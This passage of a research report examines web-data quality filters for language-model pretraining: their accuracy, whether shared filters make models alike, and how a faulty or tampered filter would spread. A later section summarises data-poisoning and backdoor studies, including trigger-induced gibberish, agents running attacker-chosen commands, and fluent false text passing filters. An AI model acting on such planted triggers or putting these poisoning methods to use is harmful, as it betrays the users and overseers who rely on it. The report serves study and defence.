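Precision is the share of the pages a classifier keeps that are good, recall is the share of good pages that it keeps, and F1 combines the two. Researchers often calculate the same scores for the rejected pages and report the average. If Almeida and colleagues did so, a score of 0.48 is much worse than it looks.

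Suppose a tenth of the pages are good and a filter rejects every page. Its precision is 0.90 and its recall is 1 for rejected pages, and both are 0 for kept pages. Averaged over the two groups, precision is 0.45, recall is 0.50 and F1 is about 0.47. The FineWeb-Edu classifier's scores are almost exactly the same, so it may have rejected nearly every Portuguese page. If so, every developer who used it on Portuguese text with the usual cut-off would lose nearly all of that text.

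A lower cut-off would help only if the classifier still ranked good Portuguese pages above bad ones, and the detailed results give little reason to think it does. When Almeida and colleagues compared the exact ratings from 0 to 5, the English FineWeb-Edu classifier's F1 was 0.13, compared with 0.43 for the new classifier. The test favours the new classifier, because GPT-4o labelled both its training data and the test data. This may inflate the 0.77, but it doesn't explain why the FineWeb-Edu classifier did no better than a filter that rejects everything.

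Rules written for English gave mixed results. Almeida and colleagues continued training a 1.1-billion-parameter English model on their Portuguese text, about 120 billion tokens before filtering. MassiveWeb's rules reduced the text to 93 billion tokens and slightly lowered the model's scores on Portuguese tasks. Adding some of C4's rules left 78 billion tokens and improved the scores, but only until training had gone through all the text once and began to repeat it. The researchers suspect that MassiveWeb's rules may have done poorly because the set-up was unusual, with a small model that had no earlier training in Portuguese.

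One team built a better classifier by translating FineWeb-Edu's rating instructions into Portuguese and following Hugging Face's method. The new classifier therefore shares FineWeb-Edu's idea of what makes a page educational, and it may have inherited any bias in those instructions.

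## Whether shared filters make models alike

Two developers whose filters discard the same pages may still produce models that fail on different questions, because the missing facts can appear elsewhere in one developer's data and training is partly random. Whether the corpora are alike, whether the models are alike, and whether shared filters are the reason are separate questions. A trained classifier can tell the main public corpora apart fairly easily. Models from different companies do make many of the same mistakes, though researchers disagree about how much of this overlap is surprising. Hardly anyone has tested whether shared filters cause it.

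### Telling corpora apart

Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained a small language model to read a passage and name the corpus it came from. They used seven corpora made from Common Crawl: C4, RefinedWeb, FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline, DolmaCC and RedPajama-V2. The last two also went through a light filter based on resemblance to Wikipedia.

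| Corpora to choose between | Accuracy by guessing | Accuracy of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| C4, FineWeb | 50% | 88% |
| C4, FineWeb, RefinedWeb | 33.3% | 74.8% |
| FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline | 33.3% | 85.2% |
| C4, FineWeb, RefinedWeb, DolmaCC, RedPajama-V2 | 20% | 60.7% |

Two machine learning researchers tried the first task on 100 passages, after studying samples from both corpora, and averaged only 63%.

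Some of the clues that identify a corpus are trivial, such as the blank lines that DCLM-Baseline's text-extraction software often puts between sentences. When Mansour and Heckel stripped the formatting from C4 and FineWeb, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 72.4%. When they had GPT-4o mini rewrite the passages, accuracy fell to 79.5%, or to 66.0% if they also told the model to avoid unnecessary formatting. A method that only counts words scored 63.5%. The corpora therefore differ in vocabulary and content as well as layout, but by less than the 87.4% accuracy suggests.

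Mansour and Heckel found that similarly filtered corpora covered a similar mix of subjects. When GPT-4o mini sorted samples into 13 categories, C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb had much the same mix, and DolmaCC and RedPajama-V2 also resembled each other. The four corpora filtered with a trained model contained far less advertising than the other three. This supports the weaker claim that similar filters make corpora more alike in subject.

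#### What the test cannot detect

The best possible accuracy at telling two corpora apart, with equal numbers of passages from each, is (1 + *d*)/2, where

*d* = ½ Σ |*p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)|.

Here *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) are the shares of the two corpora that passage *x* makes up, and the sum runs over all possible passages. The value of *d* ranges from 0 for identical corpora to 1 for corpora with no passage in common. An accuracy of 88% means that *d* is at least about 0.76 for C4 and FineWeb, so they are far from identical if differences in layout count.

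But a page missing from both corpora has *p* = *q* = 0 and adds nothing to *d*. Both could lack every page about dripping taps without affecting the classifier's accuracy. The result is good evidence that these corpora differ despite sharing a source and many filtering rules, but it is no evidence that they lack different things.

#### Fingerprints in what models write

Differences between corpora carry over into the models trained on them. Mansour and Heckel tested three public models, each trained on a single corpus: Falcon-7B on RefinedWeb, DCLM-7B on DCLM-Baseline, and a 1.8-billion-parameter model on FineWeb-Edu. They generated 8,192 passages from each model, starting each passage from a single token. A classifier trained only on the original corpora identified the correct source for 89.2% of these passages, close to its 89.8% accuracy on passages from the corpora themselves.

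A developer's choice of corpus evidently has a lasting effect on how a model writes, at least before any later training. Models trained on different corpora remain distinguishable, so models from developers who use the same dataset should share the same distinctive traits in their writing.

The corpora also differ in ways that affect prediction. Mansour and Heckel trained a small model on each corpus and measured its perplexity on the others. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which a model's prediction is split, so lower is better. On text from DCLM-Baseline, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 57.2, while the model trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 32.3. A model trained on equal parts of all seven corpora, with no more text in total, scored 33.4. The FineWeb-Edu model's higher perplexity may come partly from DCLM-Baseline's blank lines, since a model trained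 on text with few blank lines will predict them badly.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Models that write differently can still be wrong about the same things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, it counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

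| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, observed | If each model picked a wrong answer at random |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33.3% |
| Hugging Face | 42.3% | 12.7% |

The rate at which two models give the same wrong answer when both fail is different from the joint failure rate, which measures how often both fail on the same question. Two models that seldom fail on the same question can still give the same wrong answer every time both fail.

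Kim and colleagues looked for features that predict agreement between models. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing an architecture (the basic design of the network) was associated with 7.6 percentage points more agreement, and coming from the same company with 6.6 points more. On Helm, coming from the same company was associated with only 2.2 points more. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after the analysis accounted for shared architecture and company. The features explained 34% of the variation in agreement between pairs of models on Hugging Face and 61% on Helm.

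The predictors that Kim and colleagues discuss don't include training data or filters, and for most commercial models nobody outside the company could supply that information. On the Helm leaderboard, a Google model called text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models, and the leaderboard results aren't enough to identify what they share.

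The same study simulated how such agreement could affect job applicants. Each of 20 employers used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been independent and random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so the 20% doesn't measure how many were unfairly rejected.

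#### Errors measured against the same outcome

*The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the forecasting study mentioned earlier, seems to show an even stronger likeness, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 among GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Leaving out the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference.

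However, the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 or 0. Every model's error on a question therefore contains the same outcome, and this alone makes the errors correlate. Imagine two people who each write down a random number between 0 and 1 for every question, without reading it. If half the events happen, the outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each random number a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is

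(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75.

The three models forecast much better than that, so 0.75 is the wrong baseline for them, but 0 is wrong too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compares its result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those figures come from earlier research, so they don't show how strongly human errors would correlate on the same 568 questions. The models may well be much more alike than people are, but this comparison can't show by how much.

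### How much agreement to expect

Jo and colleagues object to this whole line of research on similar grounds, arguing that any claim that models agree too much depends on how much agreement the researcher expected. A simple baseline estimates expected agreement from each model's overall accuracy alone, ignoring that some questions are harder than others.

Two unrelated models can make correlated errors just because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and each model gets 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones wrong. Each model is then wrong 40% of the time overall, so the simple baseline predicts that both will be wrong on 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of the questions. But both are wrong on 1% of the easy questions and 49% of the hard ones, which averages 25%. The correlation between their errors is 0.375.

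Kim and colleagues avoid part of this problem by looking only at questions that both models got wrong. But some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If mistaken models choose three wrong options 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, two independent models will agree on 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 54%, of their shared errors. That is well above the one third expected if the options were equally tempting, and not far below the 60% observed on Helm.

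To allow for difficulty, Jo and colleagues borrowed a method from educational testing, in which the probability that model *j* gets item *i* right is

Φ(*a*ᵢθⱼ + *d*ᵢ).

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, *d*ᵢ is how easy the item is, *a*ᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the total into a probability. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so the method also accounts for wrong answers that models often choose. Only agreement that this formula doesn't predict counts as excess. Under this method, much of the apparent excess on Helm disappeared.

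A researcher could keep extending the baseline by assuming that models have separate abilities in mathematics and reading, or in twenty other subjects, and each addition would explain away more of the agreement between models. Jo and colleagues proved that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. Researchers therefore can't tell from the data alone which agreement is ordinary and which is a problem, and have to decide in advance.

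The objection doesn't undermine every finding. When Jo and colleagues described each model by two abilities instead of one, the Hugging Face models fell into two clusters. These roughly matched the models' developers and families, not their overall accuracy or strengths in particular subjects. The team concluded that some monoculture exists among these models. But models from one family tend to share data, architecture and later training, so filters are only one possible reason for the clusters.

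Adjusting for question difficulty can also hide harm from shared filters, because a question looks hard whenever all the models lack the knowledge needed to answer it. To find out whether every developer's filter removed the pages that answer it, someone has to train a model on those pages and see whether the question becomes easier.

### Other reasons models might be alike

The most obvious alternative explanation is that models learn from the same web, including its mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found that the subjects on which human forecasters were most biased before ChatGPT's release were much the same as those on which the models were later biased, with a correlation of 0.87. If this pattern holds up, models may be repeating widespread human errors that no choice of filter would remove. But the correlation rests on only five subject categories and could be chance.

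Similar architectures may also explain why models are alike. The 7.6-point figure from Kim and colleagues seems to support this, but models with the same architecture may also share a starting model or training data. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compared how models distribute their attention over the tokens in a text. Average agreement was 0.788 between models with the same architecture from different laboratories, and 0.755 between models that differed in laboratory, data and tokenizer. The gap was smaller than the variation within either group. Architecture may therefore matter less than it seems, though the paper measured the models' internal workings, not their errors.

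#### Learning from the same teacher

Developers also train models on answers written by other models, which is called distillation. Mansour and Heckel tested its effect by training Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B on GPT-4o's answers to 30,000 prompts. This reduced a classifier's accuracy at telling the two models' answers apart from 97.4% to 79.8%. They also found that a small classifier could barely distinguish GPT-4o's answers from DeepSeek-V3's on prompts from OpenHermes, a popular collection. They speculate that DeepSeek had trained on GPT-4o's answers to those prompts.

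Distillation may spread weaknesses along with style. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, estimated the smallest number of attacks needed to break the safeguards of every model in a group. A lower number means the models share more weaknesses. They made this estimate before and after training the models on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and again after further training on Claude Opus 4.6's.

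| Group | Before | After DeepSeek-R1's outputs | After Claude Opus 4.6's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, mostly Qwen | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

Part of the fall in the group measure may simply reflect individual models becoming easier to break. In a third group, of ten small models, individual robustness fell by 5.3% while the group measure fell by 15.0%. The main comparison is also between each group's earlier and later results. Comparing each group with one whose models each learned from a different teacher would show more clearly whether the shared teacher was responsible.

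#### Preference optimization

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, attribute similarity between models to preference optimization. This is a stage of post-training, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The developer shows a model pairs of answers and trains it to favour the preferred one. Begin and colleagues compared the same models before and after this stage, on questions designed to catch common misconceptions. The correlation between errors rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for an 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

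However, these correlations are between copies of one model, not between models from different developers. Copies of a model can give different answers because software picks each token partly at random. Suppose a model is wrong 30% of the time on half the questions and 70% of the time on the other half. The correlation between two copies' errors is the variance of these error rates divided by the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer, or 0.04/0.25 = 0.16. If training makes the model more decisive, so that the rates become 10% and 90%, the correlation rises to 0.64, even though the model still favours the same answer to each question as before and is still wrong half the time.

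Other results in the same study fit this reading. Reducing the randomness in how a Llama model picks its tokens raised the correlation from 0.54 to 0.85 without any retraining. Begin and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.40 between models from four different families, compared with 0.68 between copies of the same model. The experiment shows convincingly that preference optimization makes a single model's outputs more consistent, but researchers would have to measure the correlation between families before and after this stage to show that it also makes different companies' models more alike.

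### An experiment that would isolate the filter

None of these studies varies only the filter. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, a safety study. They started from *DataDecide* (2025), a public collection of models trained on 25 different corpora, including differently filtered variants of C4, FineWeb and DCLM. For each corpus, they took three 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order in which it sees the text. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which produced 150 models. Finally, they recorded how often each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 prompts that disguise a harmful request.

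| What two models have in common | Correlation of failures across prompts |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same corpus, but separate pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither corpus nor pretraining run | 0.779 |

Sharing a corpus raised the correlation by only 0.032, and sharing a pretraining run raised it by a further 0.173. The corpus mattered much more for how often a model failed overall, accounting for an estimated 49% of the variation between models (plausible range 12% to 70%).

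There is good reason to expect a different result for gaps in knowledge. Models learn to refuse mainly from safety training, which was identical for all 150, but they learn about dripping taps, if at all, from the web text that filters select. If the result did hold for knowledge, a shared filter would do little to make models fail on the same questions. The 25 corpora differ in sources and mixing as well as filters, so even the 0.032 is not the effect of filtering alone.

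A direct test would start with one pool of pages, prepared with the same extractor, language identifier and rules. One group of models would train on pages chosen by FineWeb-Edu's classifier, a second on pages chosen by DCLM's, and a third on a random sample, all with the same number of tokens, architecture and training schedule. Each group would need several runs with different seeds, because chance alone produces a lot of disagreement between models. *PolyPythias* (2025) reports that models differing only in their seed agreed on multiple-choice answers with a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.5 by the end of training.

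People who had not seen the scores would have to choose the test questions, and the questions would have to cover text that the classifiers discard. Existing benchmarks are a poor substitute because developers use them to select the filters.

This design avoids the problem of difficulty. Let *a* be the chance that a model trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection gets a particular question wrong, and *b* the chance for DCLM's selection. Two separate runs with the same filter will both be wrong with probability *a*² or *b*², depending on the filter, and one run with each filter will both be wrong with probability *ab*. On average, sharing a filter therefore adds

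(*a*² + *b*²)/2 − *ab* = (*a* − *b*)²/2

to the joint failure rate. If a question is equally hard for both groups, *a* and *b* are equal and the result is zero, however hard the question is. Nobody has to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers.

Some made-up error rates show what the results might look like:

| Where the answer appears | Wrong with FineWeb-Edu's filter | Wrong with DCLM's filter | Both wrong, same filter | Both wrong, different filters |
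|---|---|---|---|---|
| On pages both classifiers keep | 30% | 30% | 9% | 9% |
| On pages only DCLM's keeps | 80% | 40% | 40% | 32% |
| On pages both discard | 80% | 80% | 64% | 64% |

Sharing a filter matters only for pages on which the classifiers disagree, because a page that both discard is lost whichever one a developer uses. The experiment therefore needs the models trained on a random sample. If those models were wrong on 30% of the questions about pages that both classifiers discard, two of them would both fail on 9%, compared with 64% for the filtered models. The harm would then come from what the filters have in common. Since FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's classifiers both reject most pages, the last row could easily matter more than the one above it.

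Researchers could run a rough version of this test without training new models, because the DataDecide models already exist in 14 sizes. They would only need to compare the models' answers question by question instead of averaging them. Teams that develop filters could do the same with the matched models they train anyway, such as those from the 416 experiments behind DCLM's classifier. The largest DataDecide models have only 1 billion parameters and were trained on at most 100 billion tokens, so they may answer tap repair questions too poorly to reveal a gap. A larger model might learn the same fact from the few mentions that get past a filter, so even a clear result from small models would need to be checked on larger ones.

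## How one faulty or tampered filter would spread

A fault in a shared filter could reach every model trained on data it filtered, even if sharing the filter normally does little to make those models alike. The damage would depend on how a filter can affect a model, how much harmful text is already in the crawl, and when each developer starts using the faulty version.

### What a filter can and cannot do

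A filter only keeps or discards pages that are already in the crawl, so a faulty one can harm a model only by discarding useful pages or keeping harmful ones.

Omitting pages can only reduce what the crawl holds on a subject such as dripping taps, but omitting them unevenly can do more harm than leaving a simple gap. By the voting formula that Mohri and colleagues used, a filter that kept 1% of the pages with good advice and 10% of those with bad advice would cut the share for good advice from 80% to 29%, without anyone publishing new pages.

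A filter can admit harmful pages only if they are already in the crawl. It cannot add to their number, but it can raise their proportion in the text it keeps. A filter that keeps a share *r* of all text can raise the proportion of any one kind of page by a factor of at most 1/*r*. It reaches that limit only if it keeps every page of that kind. For FineWeb-Edu, which keeps about 9%, the limit is about 11 times.

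Some developers use a classifier's scores for more than deciding which pages to keep, and this can increase the effect of a wrong score. Reflection repeated high-scoring text more often in training, and NVIDIA had a language model rewrite the pages with the highest and lowest scores. If a classifier wrongly gave a harmful page a high score, such a pipeline could let the page in and also multiply its influence.

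### How little harmful text has been enough

Researchers study this by deliberately adding harmful text to a model's training data, which is called data poisoning, and testing what the model learns. In many experiments, the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular string of text, called a trigger.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean data to turn them into chatbots. When harmful text made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, three of the four intended effects survived this later training. Some models produced gibberish when given a trigger, some repeated private instructions when given another, and some favoured one product or false claim over its rival without a trigger. The fourth effect, evading safety training, did not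 survive. The gibberish effect survived even when only 0.001% of the data, or about a million tokens, was harmful.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 harmful documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish in response to a trigger. The attack worked on the largest models even though they had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

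If the number of harmful documents matters more than their share, a tampered filter makes a difference only in certain cases. Suppose a sound filter keeps 10% of the harmful documents and a tampered one keeps them all:

| Harmful documents in the crawl | Kept by the sound filter | Kept by the tampered filter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 5,000 |

If 250 documents are enough, tampering changes the outcome only in the middle row. With 100 documents, too few get through even a tampered filter, and with 5,000, enough get through even a sound one. The threshold of 250 comes from one simple effect in models far smaller than today's leading ones, so the range in which tampering matters could be quite different.

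More complicated behaviour seems to require more text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make agents (models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer) run a command chosen by an attacker. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on FineWeb, with harmful text as 0.1% of the tokens, and then trained them as agents on clean data. With the more effective of two triggers, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 10.5% for the other trigger.

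When Hu and colleagues cut the harmful text to 0.0005% of the tokens, the attack with the weaker trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. That share amounted to about 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish. The number of documents an attack needs may therefore be nearly constant only for simple effects, or it may be nearly constant but much higher for other effects.

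All three teams put the harmful text directly into the training data, so their results show what can happen once it is there, but not how likely such text is to get past the filters.

### When a shared filter is a shared defence

A popular filter that rejects harmful text protects everyone who uses it. For example, in *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) wanted to help dataset owners detect whether somebody had trained a model on their data without permission. They planted texts that taught a model a secret response, using less than 0.005% of the training tokens. When they ran a public quality classifier from NVIDIA, different from those behind Nemotron-CC, over the planted texts, it rated all of them as low quality. It would therefore have protected any developer who used it to remove low-quality text.

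These texts were easy to catch, however. They read almost like gibberish, and Bouaziz and colleagues had made no attempt to disguise them.

Fluent text is harder to recognise as harmful. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a public service that feeds AI crawlers fluent text containing deliberate mistakes. People who checked a sample of its text and code found at least one fault in 68% of the documents. The team then ran about 970 of the service's texts through reconstructions of three public pipelines.

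| Text | Kept by FineWeb's pipeline | Kept by C4's | Kept by DCLM-Baseline's |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the poisoning service | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| English pages in the unfiltered crawl (estimate) | 31% | 54% | 0.7% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

The middle row is an estimate because Zhang, Jiang and colleagues reported rates for pages in all languages, of which 28.1% were English. The estimate assumes that only English pages got through. If so, all three pipelines removed a somewhat larger share of the false text than of ordinary English pages, and the DCLM-Baseline pipeline removed almost all of the false text.

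However, the filters did not remove the false text for being false. Most of the removals came from one of the MassiveText rules, which removed genuine technical documentation even more often. The false text is written in the same style, so the rule tends to remove it too. If developers relaxed the rule to recover useful technical pages, as Reflection's findings would encourage, they could lose this accidental protection.

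The classifiers did worse on their own than the full pipelines. DCLM's classifier rated 42.6% of the false text above its cut-off, but only 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl. FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave the false text an average score of 1.21, compared with 1.14 for ordinary FineWeb text. Both averages are far below the 2.5 a page needs, so it would reject most text of either kind, but it shows no sign of distinguishing true statements from false ones.

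A public pipeline for filtering code did no better. It kept 93.6% of the service's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, though two thirds of the audited code from the service was faulty.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated outsiders planting text on other people's web pages. They used Dolma 3, the open pipeline behind Olmo 3's data, and pages from a 2025 crawl. Of the pages whose planted text survived extraction, 5.5% passed every filter, compared with 7.2% of pages with ordinary text from outsiders in the same place. The planted text was usually a small part of the page, so the filters' decisions depended mostly on the text around it. The quality classifier, which shares some of its training examples with DCLM's, kept 47% of the pages that reached it.

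Graf and colleagues estimated that an attempt to add text to a random page would get that text into the final corpus 0.13% of the time. The estimate accounts for pages that outsiders cannot add to and for text lost in extraction. Even a rate this low could matter, since Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. However, the estimate comes from one pipeline and a simulation, and it may have missed protections on some websites.

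Filters therefore seem to protect well against obvious junk but poorly against fluent falsehoods. Every developer who uses a shared filter gets both the protection and the weakness.

### Five ways for a fault to reach developers

A fault can enter at several points, and each gives different developers a chance to escape it.

| Fault | Whom it reaches, and when | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Biased labels | Everyone who uses the classifier, a dataset made with it or another classifier trained on the same labels, from the first release | Developers who use labels from another source |
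| Faulty upstream, such as a language identifier | Developers whose filters may look unrelated, when they next build a corpus with it | Developers who use another component or, if the fault is new, an older version |
| Altered classifier weights | Developers who download the altered file and then filter with it | Developers who have older copies or have already built their corpora |
| Altered derived dataset | Developers who download it after the change and train on it | Developers who have older copies |
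| Filter changed or withdrawn by its owner | Users of an online service immediately, and others at their next download | Developers who keep their own copy |

How a fault would spread depends largely on whether developers pin the filter, which means recording exactly which version of a file to download and refusing any other. Pinning blocks later changes, good or bad, but doesn't protect against a fault already in the pinned version. The number of models a fault would reach also depends on how widely developers use the filter, which the published recipes show only in part.

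#### Biased labels

A fault in the labels will probably be noticed only when people repeat the labelling. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, gave students FineWeb-Edu's rating instructions and had three of them rate each of 100 pages. The students' ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1, a later version of the model that labelled FineWeb-Edu's examples.

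The gap on ordinary pages is probably smaller. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose pages whose classifier scores changed most when a language model rewrote them. They also picked pages evenly across Llama's ratings, although high ratings are rare on the web. A sample with so many highly rated pages will include unusually many that Llama overrated by chance.

If Llama overrated every page by the same amount, developers could raise the cut-off. A bias towards one kind of page is harder to correct. To look for such a bias, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. They scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and the two classifiers NVIDIA trained for Nemotron-CC.

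| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten | Pages that failed before rewriting but passed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | About 6% |
| NVIDIA, labels from Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NVIDIA, labels from Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | About 5% |

The rewriting may have changed some of the content, so these figures are approximate. But all three classifiers evidently give higher scores for an encyclopedic style as well as for educational value. The plumber's chatty page about the dripping tap could score lower than a formal article with the same advice.

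Anyone who finds such a bias can relabel the examples, train a new classifier and run it over the original crawl.

#### Faults further upstream

NVIDIA replaced Llama as the labeller, yet its classifiers favored encyclopedic style slightly more than the one trained on Llama's ratings. Llama's ratings alone therefore cannot explain the bias. All three classifiers learned from the same sample of pages and use the same embedding model, Snowflake's Arctic-Embed-M. Either could be a shared cause, though the three labelling models may also have each independently rated the style highly.

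All three classifiers also use an embedding model that can read only 512 tokens at once. Unless the developer splits a long page into parts, nothing after the first few hundred words can affect the score. A page that begins with advertisements and explains the repair further down could score poorly on all three.

To find a fault like this, someone would have to compare the three classifiers' results with people's judgments or with those of a filter built from different parts. Comparing the three with one another would not expose it, because they would agree.

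A fault that enters an upstream component later would spread less predictably. A finished classifier normally contains its own copy of the embedding model, so a change to the original would not affect it. But developers usually run a language identifier as a separate program, so a faulty update to one such as lid-176 could affect the next corpus of every developer who downloaded the update. Each would have to rerun language identification on the raw pages.

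#### Altered weights

DCLM's classifier is a single file, so a developer who checks for tampering can detect it fairly easily. The developer can calculate a checksum, a short code that almost certainly changes if the file does, and compare it with one recorded earlier. This does not help new users with no earlier record, or anyone whose only record comes from a page the attacker could also change.

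Ordinary tests of the filter are less likely to reveal the problem. If an altered classifier makes different decisions on one page in 10,000, the share of pages it keeps can change by at most 0.01 percentage points, and a model trained on the pages it keeps would probably score the same on general benchmarks.

Once someone reports the tampering, developers who kept their original pool of pages can run both versions of the classifier, list every page the two classify differently, and repair the corpus exactly. Corpora that other people built with the altered file would need the same repair, but a developer who downloaded one might not know which version had produced it.

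#### An altered dataset

Anyone who can alter a derived dataset can add harmful text to it, so the text doesn't need to be in the crawl or get through any filter. Developers who train on the dataset without checking it will use whatever it contains. A few hundred extra documents would be hard to notice in a dataset like FineWeb, where just two of the monthly crawls account for more than 443 million documents.

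FineWeb's records make it possible to check its documents against Common Crawl's archive. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found a junk page in the dataset, they matched its timestamp to the second with a capture in the archive. The same comparison would reveal an added document that had no matching capture. It would miss an altered document if the attacker had also put it on a website that Common Crawl visited, and it would be harder to apply to Nemotron-CC's rewritten pages, whose text is supposed to differ from the original.

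#### A change by the owner

A filter's owner can cause a fault unintentionally. If a company runs a filter as an online service and updates its model when a developer is halfway through filtering a corpus, different models will have filtered the two halves. The developer could detect the change by sending the service the same few hundred pages every week and comparing the scores.

If the owner withdraws the service, the developer must find another filter, and the new corpus will not be strictly comparable with the old one. Withdrawing a downloadable filter matters less, because existing copies still work. Neither kind of withdrawal changes existing corpora or models.

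### Repairing a model that has already learned from the fault

If a faulty filter discarded useful pages, a developer could train an existing model further on them. This should fill at least part of the gap without retraining from scratch, although none of these experiments tested it. Removing the effect of harmful text is harder, because the developer may not know what the model has learned.

Standard tests give little warning. Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks with the harmful text and 58.3% without it. Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that a model trained to produce gibberish after a trigger was indistinguishable from a clean one when the trigger was absent. A developer would therefore struggle to tell from these tests whether a repair was needed or had worked.

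Further training on clean data sometimes weakens a backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then pretrained it on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. This behavior faded slowly, at a rate that varied between versions of the experiment.

Graf and colleagues found a faster decline. They trained models to prefer one of two named companies by planting text that made up 0.1% of the tokens. Before further training, their 1.3-billion-parameter model favoured the chosen company in 71.5% of comparisons, 19 percentage points more than a clean model. After training on clean instructions and safety examples, the difference was 2.6 points. Smaller models kept more of the bias.

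The results for agents suggest the opposite. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the attack worked on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage of clean post-training and on 92.7% after the last. It also worked more often in larger models, rising from 13.1% in the smallest to 92.7% in the largest. The two teams planted different kinds of behaviour and used different training, so their results need not conflict. But they don't show whether the much larger models in use today would be easier or harder to repair. Graf and colleagues warn that a developer may have to retrain from scratch.

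### What has happened so far

The clearest real case of a fault spreading through a shared dataset is LAION-5B, an index of more than five billion links to images on the web. Developers used it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. In December 2023, Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the dataset contained many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* (2024) gives a total of more than 3,000 suspected images, or roughly one link in two million, and says outside organisations confirmed a third of them.

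The links were in LAION-5B because its makers had collected them along with everything else, not because anyone had tampered with the dataset. A news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database says LAION's leaders knew this could happen. In the same report, Thiel said that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset also had the material, unless they had taken extraordinary measures to keep it out. The fault came to light because the dataset was open to outside researchers.

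Fortune (2023) reported that LAION withdrew its datasets after the finding. LAION republished LAION-5B the following year with thousands of links removed. The withdrawal stopped new downloads of the faulty version but could not change copies that people already had, or models trained on them. Thiel's report therefore included advice for people who needed to keep a copy, and advice on altering existing models. In a case like this, pinning works against the developer, who would keep using the faulty version until someone decided to replace it.

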